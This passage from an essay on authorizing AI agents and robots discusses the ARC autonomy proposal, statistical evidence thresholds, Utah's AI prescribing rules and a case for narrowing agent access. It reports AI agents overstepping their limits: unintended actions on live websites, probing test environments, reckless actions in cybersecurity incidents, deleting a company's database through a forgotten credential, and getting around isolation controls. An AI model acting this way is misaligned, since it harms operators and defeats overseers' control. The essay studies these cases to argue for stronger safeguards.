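Eide and Holt's ARC proposal has more detailed rules for these changes. An AI laboratory or benchmark group tests whether the AI model responds safely to physical limits, and an independent body certifies whether the whole robot is competent in its field. The site's operator and a named responsible person then decide whether to authorize that robot to do a particular class of task at that site.

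Eide and Holt argue that the difference between capability and permission matters more as robots gain autonomy. A remote-controlled robot causes harm only when its operator does, whereas a robot working alone can repeat an error for hours before anyone notices. They therefore want more evidence for higher levels of autonomy. It would be better to tie the evidence to the possible harm, since some devices that work alone can do very little damage. ARC does this in part by setting stricter limits for robots that touch people.

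In their worked example, a care home wants a robot to deliver meals. The robot's invented scores average 857, but it gets only 720 for handling unfamiliar situations, below the minimum of 750 set for this example. The robot can start at level A2, under supervision. To move up to A3, where it would work more independently, it has to raise that score and also meet these conditions at the care home:

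- at least 400 hours of supervised work
- no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours because of the robot's behavior
- at least 98% "fallback integrity"
- no unresolved injury or near miss

Fallback integrity measures how reliably the robot follows a fixed procedure when something goes wrong. The robot has to secure whatever it is holding, announce its status, withdraw to a safe position, notify the responsible person and wait for help. A robot that gets out of trouble by luck loses credit. This is a good feature of the test because a supervisor who sees only the delivered meals would count the lucky escape as a success.

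The numbers are less convincing. A rate of 0.25 per 100 hours allows one intervention in 400 hours. But even with no interventions in that time, the 95% upper bound would be 3/400, or 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the permitted rate. To show with 95% confidence that the robot meets the standard, the care home would need about 1,200 hours without an intervention. Eide and Holt present their thresholds as proposals that should change as evidence comes in.

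ARC's rules on when a record stops counting are stronger. Evidence from a factory doesn't count toward a care home, nor does evidence from a care home count toward a private house. ARC also limits robots that change as they work. A robot whose software is frozen, or changes only through tested releases, can reach A4. One that learns on site can reach only A3, and one that learns from a whole fleet can usually reach only A2.

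### Reducing authority and access

ARC suspends the grant of a robot that no longer meets its conditions, and the robot automatically drops one level. A minor injury or near miss also suspends the grant, and a serious injury revokes it. Similarly, a company in Utah must report a critical failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription.

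An AI may therefore need hundreds of good cases to gain freedom but can lose it after one bad case. It makes sense to restrict the AI first and investigate afterward, even though one bad case doesn't prove that it is worse than people thought, because a temporary return to full review usually does much less harm than more injuries would. A data breach may be unrelated to how well the AI prescribes, which also suggests that authority depends on more than ability.

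In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension limited what the models could reach without changing the models. Anthropic had previously tried a narrower measure, a classifier that blocks a model's action, ends the task and alerts a human if the model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access.

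A drawback of the suspension is that offline tests provide less evidence about how models would behave online. For the same reason, Eide and Holt reject factory evidence for a care home.

### When an agent can't be relied on to respect its permissions

Anthropic had to change access because narrower permissions would have achieved little. Its models had already acted outside their permissions.

If an agent doesn't reliably respect its permissions, people have to plan for everything it could do with its access, not just what it is authorized to do. Suppose the finance director limits the invoice agent to $2,000 per payment, but its bank credential would let it send $500,000. If the director can't rely on the agent to keep to its limit, he should treat $500,000 as the amount at risk and get it a narrower credential.

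Greater ability can be a reason to give an agent *less* access. The skill that makes an agent useful may also help it find a forgotten credential, as the agent that deleted PocketOS's database did, or get around the controls meant to isolate it, as OpenAI's agents did. An agent's access therefore depends partly on its skill, since a barrier that stops one model may not stop a better one. A company that installs a better model should check its barriers again, even if it grants no new permissions.

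Evaluators can test an agent's restraint, and a record of good work is a poor substitute for that test. In AuthorizationBench, the agents that completed more tasks didn't overstep less. Eide and Holt would separately test whether a robot recognizes when it shouldn't act, count that score double in healthcare and set a minimum for it. In Utah, 500 good acne prescriptions would be little evidence that the AI would leave other drugs alone if it could prescribe them. The state requires fixed rules in the software that confine prescribing to low-risk care, so this limit doesn't depend on the AI's restraint.

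Evaluators also need to know why an agent oversteps. In its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that Claude was reckless, meaning willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, and that it tended to misread evidence that it was on the real internet. A model that misjudges its situation may wrongly conclude that a rule doesn't apply and break it, so testing whether it understands the rule would miss the problem. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate the incidents, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

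For the worst kinds of harm, no practical trial could provide enough evidence of restraint. By the 3/n rule, a company would need about three million tasks without a violation to show, with 95% confidence, that an agent oversteps in fewer than one task in a million. At 1,000 tasks a day, that would take more than eight years, and the company would have to use the same model throughout. If a single violation could be catastrophic, the company should make sure the agent cannot get the access needed to commit it, however good the agent's record is.
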